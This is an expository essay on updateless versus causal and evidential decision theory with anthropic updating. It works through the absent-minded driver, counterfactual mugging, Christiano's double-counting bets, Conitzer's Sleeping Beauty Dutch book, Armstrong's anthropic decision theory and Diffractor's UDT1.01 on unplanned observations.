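Jessica Taylor (2016), in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, proves the causal half of this pairing for a broad class of problems. The agent moves through a series of states, sees an observation in each, and must base its choice on that observation alone because it remembers nothing earlier. Different states can produce the same observation. Counterfactual mugging and both versions of Newcomb's problem fit this description if Omega runs a copy of the agent.

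Let N(s) be the expected number of visits to state s under a policy. Let Q(s, a) be the expected utility of taking action a in s and following the policy from then on. After an observation o, a causal reasoner with self-indication ranks actions by

Σ N(s) × Q(s, a)

where s runs over the states that produce o. (Dividing by the total number of expected visits would turn the N(s) into probabilities without changing the ranking.) Suppose the policy sometimes takes an action that ranks below another. Shifting a small amount of probability from the worse action to the better one then changes the policy's value at a rate equal to the difference between their sums. The change is an improvement, so the policy wasn't optimal. Every policy that is optimal by the prior must therefore be stable, meaning that a causal reasoner with self-indication who expects to follow it has no reason to depart from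 it.

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had proved a version of this result in 1997, in the paper that introduced the absent-minded driver. The driver passes two identical intersections and can't remember at the second whether he has already passed the first. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, the trip is worth

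4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The best value of p is 2/3, which makes the trip worth 4/3. Suppose the driver has adopted this policy and finds himself at an intersection. On an average trip he visits the first intersection once and the second 2/3 times, so self-indication gives them credences of 3/5 and 2/5. Leaving is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing from the first intersection is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, because he will leave at the second with probability 1/3. Continuing from the second is worth 1. Continuing is therefore worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6 on average, the same as leaving, so he has no reason to change his policy. Both values exceed 4/3 because self-indication gives extra weight to trips that reach both intersections, but this doesn't affect the comparison.

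In a comment on Taylor's post, Caspar Oesterheld gives the evidential counterpart. If o occurs n times in a history h with probability P(h), self-sampling gives each occurrence a credence of P(h) / (n × P(o)), where P(o) is the probability that o occurs at least once. The evidential reasoner assumes the same response at all n places, so their contributions add up to P(h) × U(h) / P(o). In Taylor's setting, neither P(o) nor the probability of any history without o can depend on the response to o. Evidential value therefore ranks responses the same way as prior expected utility does with the rest of the policy held constant. For the driver, the evidential value of continuing with probability p is exactly 4p − 3p².

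Wei Dai replied that dividing the probabilities among the places and then adding them up again has no effect. Oesterheld agreed about the mathematics and said the only aim was a version of evidential decision theory with the self-locating beliefs people expect it to have. He also warned that the proof covers only dependence between places with the same observation. Conitzer had shown that the result fails if an evidential agent also considers correlations between symmetrical situations that look different.

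### Stable policies that are not the best

The converse of Taylor's theorem is false. A stable policy need not be optimal, for the same reason that players with a common goal can get stuck in an equilibrium that is bad for all of them. Dai illustrated this by changing the driver's payoffs to 1 for leaving at the first intersection, 0 for leaving at the second, and 2 for driving past both. The driver should always continue, which gets him 2. But if he expects always to leave, he is certain that he is at the first intersection. If he continued just this once, he would leave at the second and get 0 instead of 1, so he leaves.

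The trip is now worth 1 − p + 2p². Always continuing yields 2, always leaving yields 1, and continuing with probability 1/4 yields 0.875, the lowest value of any policy. All three policies are stable, but an evidential reasoner avoids the last two because it varies the choice at both intersections together.

The same problem can affect an agent facing Omega. Suppose Omega runs two simulations on heads and awards the $10,000 only if both pay. An agent that expects to refuse will reason that if it is a simulation, the other one will refuse too, so paying would achieve nothing. This makes refusing stable, even though paying is worth $4,950 by the prior. If the prize is only $60, paying is stable even though it loses $20 on average. An agent that expects to pay has a credence of 2/3 that it is a simulation whose refusal would forfeit the whole prize, and 2/3 × $60 is more than 1/3 × $100.

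Abram Demski had equated three theories: causal decision theory with self-indication, evidential decision theory with self-sampling, and Dai's first version of UDT. After Dai replied, he withdrew the claim and adopted Dai's ranking, which orders the theories by how well they coordinate an agent's choices. The causal theory comes last because it can't even coordinate choices made on the same observation. The evidential theory can do that but can't coordinate responses to different observations. In Dai's offer of $10 or $20, an evidential agent takes $10 on one face of the coin if it expects to take $10 on the other. Dai thought that his first version of UDT could probably handle some such cases, while others would need UDT 1.1.

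Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) treat the causal and evidential pairings as two equilibrium concepts for games with imperfect recall, distinct from optimality by the prior. They relate all three to solutions of a polynomial maximisation problem. The formula for the driver's trip is a small polynomial of this sort. The causal reasoner looks only at the polynomial's slope, so it can stop at a local maximum that is not the highest, or even at a local minimum.

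An agent that relies on a simulation node to justify a full update needs both the right credences and a way to select the best of its stable policies. The obvious way is to compare their values under the prior.

### A faithful copy that cares about the real agent

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* argues that a reliable predictor is almost certainly a reliable simulator, because an agent could defeat the prediction by basing its choice on any internal process the predictor couldn't reach. This is plausible for a predictor that remains reliable against agents trying to outwit it. But with the amounts of money in Nesov's example, an accuracy above 50.5 per cent is enough to make the case for paying Omega. A good judge of character could predict that well without simulating anyone, as the driver who rescues Parfit's hitchhiker presumably does.

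But the agent doesn't have to be certain that Omega runs simulations. Suppose Omega is always right, but the agent thinks there is only a 2 per cent chance that it predicts by simulation. Under self-indication, the agent's credence in being simulated is 0.02/1.02, or just under 2 per cent, and paying is worth about $98. The required credence is 1/101, the same as the credence in heads that an anchor needed, because being simulated implies that the coin landed heads. With a smaller prize, uncertainty about Omega's method can change whether paying is worthwhile. If the prize is $200 and the chance of simulation is 40 per cent, paying is worth about −$14 after the update but $50 under the prior.

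The argument also requires the copy to care about money that it will never receive. If it cares only about its own simulated bank balance, paying gains it nothing and both versions of the agent refuse. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* acknowledges that this may be a weak point, but notes that a designer would want a utility-maximising agent to act for its real counterpart. The assumption holds automatically if the agent's utility function refers to the state of the outside world, since a faithful copy has the same utility function. It is harder to defend for someone whose goal is "whatever is best for me", because the copy would have to think of the real agent as itself, and philosophers disagree about whether an exact copy is the same person.

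Finally, the agent must be able to doubt what it sees. Nesov stipulated that Omega is honest, but Omega tells the simulation that a coin landed tails when it landed heads. The stipulation must therefore cover only what Omega tells real people. Otherwise the agent could trust Omega's word and conclude that it isn't simulated. More generally, the argument fails for anyone who holds that seeing a coin land tails gives them as evidence the fact that it landed tails. Conditioning on that fact leaves only the real request, where paying is a loss.

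Any visible difference between the agent and the copy has the same effect. Cooper and colleagues give the example of twins in a prisoner's dilemma who wear different-coloured shoes. If each twin considers only places that match her own evidence, she knows which twin she is, and causal reasoning leads her to defect. The shoes don't make the twins' decisions any less similar, so defecting is still the worse policy.

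Sometimes the copy can't be both faithful and deceived. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with the parity of a distant digit of π, and the agent computes the digit before it answers. The digit is even, which counts as tails. If it had been odd, a faithful simulation would have computed the digit and found that Omega's report was false. To learn how the agent responds to a verified report, Omega would have to interfere with the simulation's arithmetic. An agent that trusts its calculation can therefore conclude that it is real, and if it updates fully, it should refuse.

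### Predictors that do not simulate

Suppose the agent learns that Omega never simulates anyone, and instead proves a theorem about what the agent's program would do. Then no copy of the agent is told "tails" when the coin lands heads, so an agent that updates fully on the report again compares −$100 for paying with $0 for refusing. Paying still has an expected value of $4,950 under the prior.

Cooper and colleagues consider whether the agent should still give some credence to being the prediction. They suggest that whether an agent identifies with something might depend only on how that thing functions. If a prediction always matches the agent's choice, it may not matter whether a detailed copy produced it. *SUDT*, a post that sets out a simplified updateless theory, defends the updateless answer with "l-zombies", minds that would be conscious if anyone ran them but that nobody runs. It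 then argues that the answer holds even if no l-zombies exist.

To develop their suggestion, Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor by a function F that gives the probability of each prediction for each policy the agent might follow. They then look for an imaginary set of simulations that would produce the same function. For example, a predictor in Newcomb's problem that is right 75 per cent of the time behaves like one that tosses a coin, guesses at random on heads, and simulates the agent on tails. Self-indication then gives the agent a credence of 1/3 in being simulated. Taking only the closed box is therefore better by 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667. Multiplying by 1.5, the expected number of times the agent chooses, gives $499,000. This is exactly the difference between the policies' values under the prior, which are $750,000 for taking only the closed box and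 $251,000 for taking both.

A more complicated example involves twins called Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora decides twice, without remembering the first occasion, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If she does, Dorothea gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. Otherwise Dorothea gets 0 or 2. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

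F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

The formula is what one would get if, on each occasion, Theodora ran three copies of Dorothea, did what the majority did with probability 5/6, and did the opposite otherwise. Theodora isn't actually simulating anyone, but including the six imaginary copies alongside the one real Dorothea gives Dorothea a credence of 6/7 in being a copy. Causal reasoning then has three stable policies: always defecting, cooperating with probability 0.36, and cooperating with probability 0.88. The last is the best policy by the prior, and the middle one is the worst.

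An exact model of this kind exists if F can be written as a polynomial with no negative coefficients. If F is only continuous, models with enough simulations can approximate it arbitrarily closely. If F is differentiable, the agent can use a rule that Cooper and colleagues call Generalised Generalised Thirding. This rule weights the agent's credence in being each predictor or twin by how strongly that party's behaviour responds to small changes in the agent's policy. The policy that is best according to the prior is always stable under this rule.

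The method's guarantees don't apply when F is discontinuous. For example, a predictor that reads the agent's source code might predict payment whenever the probability of paying is above 1/2 and refusal whenever it is below, which makes F jump at 1/2. Cooper and colleagues prove that there is a problem with a discontinuous F for which no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes the best policy stable for a causal reasoner. They call a theory reasonable if it has the agent give some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, expect its own action to make that copy's matching action more likely, and give no credence to being somewhere it has no chance of being.

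It is also unclear what these credences mean. The modeler can always add another imaginary simulation whose output the predictor ignores, which changes the agent's credence in being simulated but not the set of stable policies. If Omega really runs copies, the agent can be right or wrong about how many there are, but if the predictor doesn't simulate, the modeler chooses the number.

Before it can construct the credences, the agent also needs F, which describes how the prediction varies with its policy. A causal theorist who regards a finished prediction as fixed will say that this variation is mere correlation and gives no reason to act. The objection fails if the simulations are real, because a simulated agent's choice then causes the prediction. An agent that only imagines the simulations can't give this reply, so it must already accept that the prediction's dependence on its policy matters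 to its choice. But then it can calculate the best policy directly from F and its prior, without supposing that it might be a simulation.

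## Copies that share evidence and stakes

Even when nobody predicts or simulates the agent, a full update can go wrong if many copies of the agent have separate evidence about the same fact and care about the same total. Paul Christiano works through such a case in *EDT with updating double counts* (EDT is evidential decision theory).

Christiano imagines a bet on a mathematical statement X, which he initially thinks has a probability of 1/2. A calculator that is right 99 per cent of the time then indicates that X is true. The bet wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. This looks like a bad bet, because 99 per cent confidence justifies risking at most $99 to win $1. But suppose the universe is large enough to contain N copies of him who all face this decision, and he wants to maximise their total winnings.

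After updating, he gives X a probability of 0.99. If X is true, 0.99N calculators show "true". He expects everyone who sees that reading to choose as he does, so betting wins $0.99N. If X is false, only 0.01N calculators show "true", and betting loses $10N. He therefore values the bet, in dollars, at

0.99 × 0.99N − 0.01 × 10N = 0.88N

and accepts it. Judged from the prior, the policy of betting on a reading of "true" is worth

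1/2 × 0.99N − 1/2 × 10N = −4.505N

The update makes X 99 times as likely as its negation. The agent then uses the same evidence again when it counts 99 times as many bets if X is true as if X is false. It will therefore risk up to 99 × 99 = $9,801 to win $1, while the best policy risks at most $99.

The decomposition from earlier sections shows where the loss comes from. Let o be "my own calculator shows true", which has probability 1/2 under any policy. If the agent's own calculator shows "false", other copies still see "true" and bet, and their bets lower the total by 9.89N on average. A full update discards this term. The average of 0.88N and −9.89N is −4.505N, the value of the policy.

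The result holds only if the calculators make their errors independently and X has the same truth value for every copy, as a mathematical statement does. If the calculators shared a design fault and all gave the same reading, all N copies would bet or none would, and the number of bettors would favour neither side. If each copy bet on a separate coin, the group would contain winners and losers in known proportions, and the limit would again be $99.

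The number of copies matters too. An agent that sees "true" counts itself and, if X is true, expects 99 per cent of the others to see the same. If X is false, it expects 1 per cent of them to. Its limit is therefore

99 × [1 + 0.99(N − 1)] / [1 + 0.01(N − 1)]

| Number of copies | Most the agent will risk to win $1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | $99 |
| 2 | $195 |
| 10 | $900 |
| 100 | $4,926 |
| 1,000 | $8,918 |

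The limit approaches $9,801 as N grows. The best policy's limit is $99 in every row.

### Removing one assumption at a time

The double count occurs only if the agent values all the copies' winnings equally, has copies whose choices match its own, reasons evidentially, and makes a full update. Dropping any one of these assumptions brings the limit back to $99.

| Agent | Factor from credence in X | Factor from counting bets | Longest odds it accepts |
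|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all four conditions | 99 | 99 | 9,801 to 1 |
| Cares only about its own winnings | 99 | 1 | 99 to 1 |
| Has copies whose choices are unrelated to its own | 99 | 1 | 99 to 1 |
| Reasons causally | 99 | 1 | 99 to 1 |
| Keeps its prior credence in X | 1 | 99 | 99 to 1 |
| Reasons causally and keeps its prior credence | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |

Removing two assumptions can overcorrect. The agent in the last row ignores its calculator and turns down a 50-to-1 bet that it would accept under the best policy.

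Christiano accepts evidential reasoning but rejects updating. On his view, the usual arguments for updating are about how an agent should bet, and an evidential agent already gets the right odds by counting the copies that would make the same bet. He thinks updating describes part of that calculation, so the agent shouldn't also update before doing it.

UDT agrees, but a copy following UDT can still use its updated odds as a shortcut. If it treats its own bet as the only one and gives X a probability of 0.99, it makes the choice that is best for the group. The shortcut works because the group's payoff is the sum of the copies' winnings. If the copies cared only about whether the group ended up ahead, each copy's probability of 0.99 would be a poor guide to the value of a policy of betting. With many copies, that policy would put the group ahead if X were true and behind if X were false, and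 the prior gives each case a probability of one half.

One reader of Christiano's essay noticed that reinforcement learning could produce the same mistake in agents that never calculate a probability. For example, many identical learners might be rewarded according to their combined winnings. In each round, chance determines whether the bet is offered to the learners who saw "true" or to those who saw "false". Many learners are rewarded for betting when those offered the bet are right, because they are then in the majority, but few are penalized when they are wrong, because they are then in the minority. Training can therefore reinforce betting even though the learners as a whole lose money on average.

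### Whose winnings count

An agent that cares only about its own winnings can safely update on the calculator, but it isn't always clear which winnings are its own. Christiano gives the example of a person split into copies A and B, who will live in separate but otherwise identical worlds. Each has a button. A's button takes $1 from A and gives B $2, while B's button does nothing.

If the copies can't tell which they are, even a selfish evidential reasoner presses, because it has an even chance of losing $1 or gaining $2. If a selfish A sees the letter "A" on the wall, it refuses. An agent that chose its policy before the split and counted both futures as its own would press even after seeing the letter.

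UDT can't settle this disagreement by itself, because its formula needs a utility for each complete history, and "what happens to me" doesn't determine one until somebody specifies who "me" includes. Christiano treats the question as one of values or identity. He points out that any two agents could gain by committing to care about each other, and that A and B are unusually well placed to do so because they start out identical. But if A made no such commitment and places no value on B's money, it has a good reason to update fully on the letter.

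Christiano also describes a narrower update that an impartial agent can make. A reader suggested excluding worlds where the agent doesn't exist, and Christiano proposed instead excluding only those where its present decision has no effect. Excluding these worlds doesn't change how the agent ranks its options. With many calculators, some copy sees "true" whether or not X is true, so the agent can't exclude either possibility and bets at no more than 99 to 1.

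Excluding worlds where the agent doesn't exist can remove more. In transparent Newcomb, it would let an agent that sees a full box ignore the case where the box is empty, even though the agent's disposition helps determine which case occurs. Christiano's version avoids this, but an agent has to know what its decision affects before it can exclude anything, and this version doesn't help it find out. The reader concluded that skipping the update would be simpler.

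### Nesov's calculator

Vladimir Nesov devised a puzzle in which updating on a calculator's answer misleads an agent about a different branch. A candidate taking a test must say whether a complicated formula Q is even or odd. The candidate has no reason to favour either answer and uses a calculator that is right 99 per cent of the time. It shows "even". Omega then asks the candidate what to write on the test sheet in the counterfactual where the calculator showed "odd" for the same formula, and will write that answer regardless of what the candidate there would have written.

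Under UDT, the candidate should tell Omega to write "odd", although Q has the same value in both situations and the candidate is now 99 per cent sure that it is even. The instruction takes effect only where the calculator shows "odd", which is far more likely if Q is odd. Suppose a correct answer scores 100. Under the prior, writing each situation's own reading on its sheet has an expected score of 99. Writing "even" on both sheets has an expected score of 50, because it is right only if Q is even.

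Suppose the situations are real branches and the candidate wants as many correct sheets as possible. Writing "even" in the branches that show "odd" corrects 1 per cent of all sheets if Q is even and spoils 99 per cent if Q is odd. With updated credences, the expected change in the percentage of correct sheets is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0

With the prior credences, it is −49. After the update, the loss from the instruction no longer appears in the candidate's calculation, so the candidate is indifferent between the two answers.

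Whether the updated calculation gives the correct answer depends on how Omega chooses whom to visit. One participant in the discussion supposed that Omega visits a branch at random and copies its answer to all the others. Every sheet is then right with probability 0.99, which gives an expected score of 99, the same as leaving the sheets alone. The updated calculation is correct in that version. But in Nesov's version Omega visits only where the calculator shows "even", and the candidate can't tell the versions apart just from having seen "even" and met Omega.

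In a more extreme variant, the candidate uses a method that fails once in a trillion uses, while the counterfactual candidate has only an old calculator that fails once in ten. The updateless answer is still to write what the old calculator shows. Many people will find this hard to accept, since the candidate has almost conclusive evidence that the calculator's answer is false. A defender can reply that the policy also applies to the sheets if Q has the other value, and that, according to the prior, the old calculator is right on nine-tenths of the sheets in question.

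The discussion also produced a test for when an agent may update on an observation: updating must lead to the same choice as an updateless analysis that doesn't take the observation for granted. The proposer divided the agent's information into what stays the same every time its decision procedure runs and what varies. The agent can always update on the shared part, but it can update on the varying part only if its choice has no consequences where that part is different. Christiano's copies can therefore update on the terms of the bet and the reliability of the calculators, but not on the reading.

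The proposer also warned against updating only partially. Imagine an urn with 90 per cent red balls and 10 per cent blue, or the reverse, each with probability 1/2. Someone draws a red ball and puts it back. The next draw earns 1 if its colour matches and loses 2 if it doesn't. The colours match with probability 0.82, so the draw is worth 0.46. An agent that takes the red ball for granted when it works out the payoffs, but still gives red a probability of 1/2 on the next draw, values the draw at −0.5.

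Nesov replied that the real danger is updating away something the agent controls, since terms it can't influence don't affect which strategy is best. The two positions are compatible, because the urn agent's mistake is to use the observation in one part of the calculation and ignore it in another. A complete updateless analysis would include both possible first draws. As a practical test, though, the proposal saves no work when the agent has to do the updateless analysis anyway, and it won't persuade someone who rejects the prior as the standard.

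### A sure loss for evidential reasoners

Evidential reasoning with self-sampling avoids Christiano's double count. Self-sampling leaves the agent's credence near 1/2 because, when there are many copies, somebody almost certainly sees "true" whether or not X is true. But this fails if copies make matching choices even when they observe different things. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2015) demonstrates this with bets that an evidential agent accepts one by one, although together they guarantee a loss.

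Beauty wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Before the experiment, a bookmaker sells Beauty a bet for 20 that pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, the bookmaker offers her another bet for 24 that pays 33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite colour to Monday's.

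| Second coin | Result of the first bet | Result of the bets in white and black rooms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| Opposite | −20 | +9 + 9 | −2 |

The first bet is worth 1 in expectation. When Beauty wakes in a white room, three equally likely possibilities remain under both self-indication and self-sampling. In two of them, the second coin gave the opposite colour. She expects to make the same choice in white and black rooms, so she values accepting at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4. Under the prior probabilities, always accepting is worth 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3.

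Beauty's calculation leaves out the case where Monday's room is black and Tuesday's is grey, because the white walls she sees rule it out. But her disposition to accept bets in black rooms loses 24 in that case. Conitzer compares this to a selection bias, because Beauty considers black rooms only in the cases where betting in them pays.

A causal reasoner counts only the present bet, values it at −2, and refuses. Conitzer therefore treats the case as a serious problem for evidential decision theory. On Christiano's approach, the error comes from the update. An agent that excludes only the worlds its decision doesn't affect will keep the black-and-grey case, get a value of −3, and refuse as well. One reader of *EDT with updating double counts* took Conitzer's bets as a reason not to combine evidential reasoning with any updating on empirical evidence.

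An evidential theorist could deny that a choice in a white room is evidence about black rooms. Conitzer answers by supposing that a neurological examination has shown that room colour doesn't influence Beauty's decisions. She would then be unreasonable to treat the choices as unconnected, and 99 per cent confidence that they match is enough for the bets to work. The bookmaker needs no information that Beauty lacks. Memory loss isn't necessary either, since two separate Beauties who share a bank account and reason alike will lose in the same way.

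People who give heads a credence of 1/2 in the original Sleeping Beauty problem have their own reason to prefer evidential reasoning, because Christopher Hitchcock constructed bets that guarantee them a loss if they reason causally. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends their credence by arguing that causal decision theory is unsuitable for the problem. That argument answers Hitchcock's bets but not Conitzer's, which guarantee evidential reasoners a loss whichever credence they prefer in the original problem.

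### A defence of updating

Anthony DiGiovanni, in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, accepts that evidential agents who update will make bets that look bad from the prior, but denies that this shows a mistake. Suppose Beauty uses self-indication in the original problem. On Sunday she can take a bet that wins 17 on heads and loses 14 on tails, and at each awakening she can take another that loses 19 on heads and wins 6 on tails. When she wakes, she gives tails a credence of 2/3 and expects to accept at both awakenings if the coin landed tails, so she values the second bet at 1/3 × (−19) + 2/3 × 12, or about 1.67. If she takes every bet, she loses 2 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

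According to DiGiovanni, a Beauty who can bind herself on Sunday will foresee the loss and commit to taking only the first bet. If she wakes without having made a commitment, she does have reason to think tails likely, and the second bet is good by her present beliefs whether or not she took the first. The guaranteed loss is a fault only from a perspective she no longer has. DiGiovanni cites the philosopher Brian Hedden, who holds that the stages of one person's life are related to each other much as separate people are. Separate people can bring about a bad joint result without any of them being irrational.

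DiGiovanni also objects to choosing an updating rule by its effect on bets. In Christiano's case, whether an update does harm depends on whether the agent is selfish and whether it reasons evidentially. An agent unsure about either question would have to adjust its opinion of X to reflect its uncertainty about ethics or decision theory, which seems the wrong basis for an opinion about mathematics. Conitzer's bets support this objection by showing that even the much weaker update of self-sampling doesn't guarantee good results as judged by the prior.

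A UDT agent has a good answer to the complaint about beliefs. It can agree that X is 99 per cent likely, just as an agent that pays Omega can be certain that the coin fell tails. But it refuses to use that probability to weight the winnings of every copy whose choice matches its own. A change in the agent's values changes how it uses the probability of X in its decisions, but needn't change the probability itself.

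Another reader compared the two calculations to two recipes for purple paint, one adding the red at the start and the other at the end. Each recipe works, but following both adds too much red. DiGiovanni replied that self-indication is a theory of what to believe and evidential decision theory is a theory of what to do, so they aren't two attempts at the same task. He also rejected the assumption that decisions should aim at the best result as judged by the prior.

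The remaining disagreement is about the anchor. DiGiovanni thinks an agent that can modify itself should become something like Son of X, anchored at the beliefs it has at the time. One reader found it strange that nearly all later agents would then have stopped updating. DiGiovanni answered that, unlike him, those agents had been bound by their predecessors. His defence thus justifies updating on evidence that came before any commitment, but it gives an agent with an earlier anchor no reason to bet at 9,801 to 1.

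### Anthropic decision theory

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, tries to find the right decision without assigning probabilities to which copy one is. At each awakening, Beauty can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she wants to maximise the total gain, a policy of paying £x is worth

1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 3x/2

so she should pay up to two-thirds of a pound. If she cares about the average gain per awakening, it is worth 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x, and she should pay no more than 50p. By comparison, an evidential reasoner who updates by self-indication and values the total will pay up to 80p.

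How much a selfish agent should pay also depends on the definition of selfishness. Armstrong imagines a version in which the coin determines whether one or two copies exist. Someone who values only the gains of her own body, and is indifferent to worlds where she doesn't exist, should pay up to two-thirds of a pound. Someone who also counts whichever copy exists on heads as herself should pay at most half a pound. Armstrong suspects that selfishness isn't a stable idea, because agents who could change their definition of it would have a reason to.

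Three principles support these prices. First, an agent can commit its future selves to a decision if they remember the commitment and share its preferences. Second, how a problem came about makes no difference if the agents, options, probabilities and consequences are the same. Third, agents should make the same choices in any two problems that offer the same possible joint decisions with the same utilities. Armstrong needs the third principle only for the selfish cases.

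The second principle conflicts with DiGiovanni's defence. It requires copies created after the toss, who have no earlier self, to choose as if an earlier Beauty had made a commitment for them. To motivate it, Armstrong imagines that Beauty has forgotten her life before Monday. He thinks she should not pay to recover those memories before deciding. DiGiovanni could reply that the memories might include a promise, and that whether an agent has bound itself is a relevant fact about its situation. Someone who agrees with DiGiovanni can accept Armstrong's prices for a Beauty who commits on Sunday and reject them for copies with no past.

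A causal theorist may object that the third principle tacitly assumes evidential reasoning by considering only joint decisions. Armstrong responds that even causal agents would want others, including their own future copies, to follow the principle, so selfish agents can regard it as a mutually beneficial deal. This gives them a reason to make the deal in advance, but it is less clear why a selfish copy that never made the deal should follow it.

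The agent's values can change the answer in Christiano's case too. Averaging over all N copies gives the same limit of 99 to 1 as adding up their winnings, because N is fixed. But if the agent averages only over the copies whose calculators show "true", its limit is even odds. Under the prior, that group is equally likely to be all winners or all losers, and the average doesn't reflect how much larger the group is when X is true. Armstrong notes a similar effect in the coupon problem, where caring about the average welfare of a large outside population raises Beauty's price from 50p towards two-thirds of a pound.

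For agents that aren't identical, Armstrong's theory relies on "self-confirming linkings". A linking is a restriction on the joint decisions two agents could make, and it is self-confirming if it becomes true when both agents believe it. If two agents in a prisoner's dilemma believe they will choose alike, both cooperate, which makes the belief true. The belief that they will choose differently is false, because it leads both to defect.

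The agents then maximise expected utility using the ordinary prior probabilities and any such linkings they share. But the belief that the other agent will decide independently can also be self-confirming, and Armstrong says that causal decision theory can be seen as accepting it. Agents therefore need another way to choose between linkings. When the agents differ, they may also disagree about how to divide the gains from cooperating, and Armstrong considers the theory incomplete without an agreed method for this.

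## Learning and observations that no plan covered

In all the cases so far, the agent could list everything it might observe, and it knew how its choices affected each branch. Real agents can rarely do either. If an agent receives one of two signals each day and then picks one of two actions, over three days it has 14 possible situations to plan for and 16,384 policies to choose from. Over ten days it has 2,046 situations, and the number of policies has 616 digits. To rank the policies, the agent would also have to know how everyone who predicts it responds to each one. In *UDT1.01*, a series of posts on adapting UDT to agents with limited computing power, Diffractor (2024) complains that people usually put all this knowledge into the prior without explaining how the agent could have acquired it.

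### Plannable and unplanned observations

Diffractor counts as an observation any information that affects what the agent does. An observation is plannable if the agent could work out its response ahead of time, and unplanned if the agent couldn't or didn't include a response to it in its policy. Omega's report that the coin landed tails and a forecast of rain are both plannable. But if the agent estimates that being a payer raises its chance of the $10,000 by 90 percentage points, that number affects its choice as much as the coin does, yet its policy has no entry that begins "if my estimate is 90", because the agent needs the estimate to write the policy.

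Most results of an agent's own reasoning are unplanned in this way. Suppose an agent runs a logical inductor for a month, uses the inductor's estimates to choose a policy, and keeps that policy permanently. Everything it later sees in the world is plannable, but the estimates were unplanned because the agent just reacted to them.

The agent could try to plan for them too, with entries such as "if I calculate that Omega is usually right, pay". But to choose a good entry, it has to calculate what would follow from having it, and that calculation produces results it has no plan for either. Each attempt makes the table of responses much larger and still leaves out new observations.

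Both ways of justifying a full update therefore depend on unplanned observations. An agent that anchors its prior before Omega's toss has already reacted to whatever it had worked out by then. An agent that draws a decision tree must already have worked out what Omega responds to in order to know where to put the Omega node.

### The case for deciding later

If an agent can't plan for what it will discover by thinking, it can still leave the decision to its later self. In an example from cousin_it, one of two envelopes contains $100, and opening the other costs $10,000. A long calculation would reveal which is which. Without the result, opening either envelope has an expected value of 1/2 × 100 − 1/2 × 10,000 = −4,950 dollars, so the agent should leave both closed and get nothing. If it has time to finish the calculation, it can open the right envelope and get $100.

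The general argument is short. Let V(a) be the value that the later self will assign to action a. The later self will choose the action with the highest value, which is at least V(a) whichever action a is. Taking the present self's expectation of both sides gives

E[max V(a)] ≥ max E[V(a)]

The expected maximum is at least the maximum expectation. With the envelopes, the expected maximum is 100 and the maximum expectation is 0. This gives no reason to wait for plannable observations, because a policy can include the best response to each of them, provided that their probabilities don't depend on the policy. When an observation is unplanned, waiting lets the agent choose its action based on something its policy doesn't cover.

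To conclude that waiting is at least as good as deciding now, the agent must also assume that choosing an action now is worth no more than the value it expects its later self to assign to that action. Diffractor calls this the most critical and dubious step, and points out that it fails when somebody can see early commitments but can't predict later choices.

In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or dare. With the payoffs from Macé, Clifton and Kollin's *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Alice gets −10 if both dare, −1 if only she swerves, and 0 if only the other driver swerves. Suppose the other driver will dare unless he sees her throw her steering wheel out of the window. If she throws it out now, he swerves and she gets 0. If she waits, he dares, and her later self will value daring at −10 and swerving at −1. Daring is worth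 10 more as a visible commitment than as a later choice, so she shouldn't wait. If the other driver could accurately predict her later choice, he wouldn't need to see her throw out the wheel.

Waiting can also fail because the later self makes predictable mistakes. Suppose the calculation about the envelopes is wrong 5 per cent of the time, but the later self will treat it as infallible. It will open the envelope indicated by the calculation, expecting to gain $100. By the present self's estimate, that choice is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 10,000 = −405 dollars, so the agent does better to leave both envelopes closed. The inequality still holds, but its left side now uses the later self's overconfident estimate.

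The first proofs that a UDT agent wouldn't want to modify itself avoided such mistakes by assuming that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* replaces that assumption with a condition on a logical inductor. It also weakens the assumption of "faith in joint argmax", which concerns the agent's confidence in the best joint choice of its responses. That confidence can now fall short of the ideal if the average shortfall tends to zero as the agent learns, so the agent can make mistakes early on as long as they matter less and less.

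### Whose beliefs to use

An agent that keeps learning has many past selves, and they disagree about how its choices affect other branches. Under the UDT1.01 rule, whose opinion counts depends on what the choice affects.

| What the choice affects | Example | Whose beliefs the agent uses |
|---|---|---|
| The future | Taking an umbrella | Its own, as they are now |
| The past, through a prediction | The hitchhiker's payment in town | Those of the past self whom the prediction affected |
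| Another branch | Paying Omega after tails | Those of the latest self that didn't yet know the outcome |

The agent adds these effects together and corrects for anything that a past self could have gained by committing early and expected its later self to overlook, as in the example of Alice's steering wheel.

Diffractor argues that the agent should defer to the best-informed self that could still have bound it and hadn't yet seen the outcome. A later self has already seen tails and no longer cares about heads, and an earlier one would have left the decision to a better-informed successor. A counterpart in the heads branch can't bind the agent, and if the branches differ over a digit of π, there may be no fact about what that counterpart would believe.

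An agent that follows this rule may judge one effect of an action by its current beliefs, another by the beliefs it held yesterday, and a third by those it held last year. If nobody predicted its choice and nothing in another branch depends on that choice, only the first row of the table applies. The agent then updates fully, judging its options by everything it now knows and considering only what can still happen.

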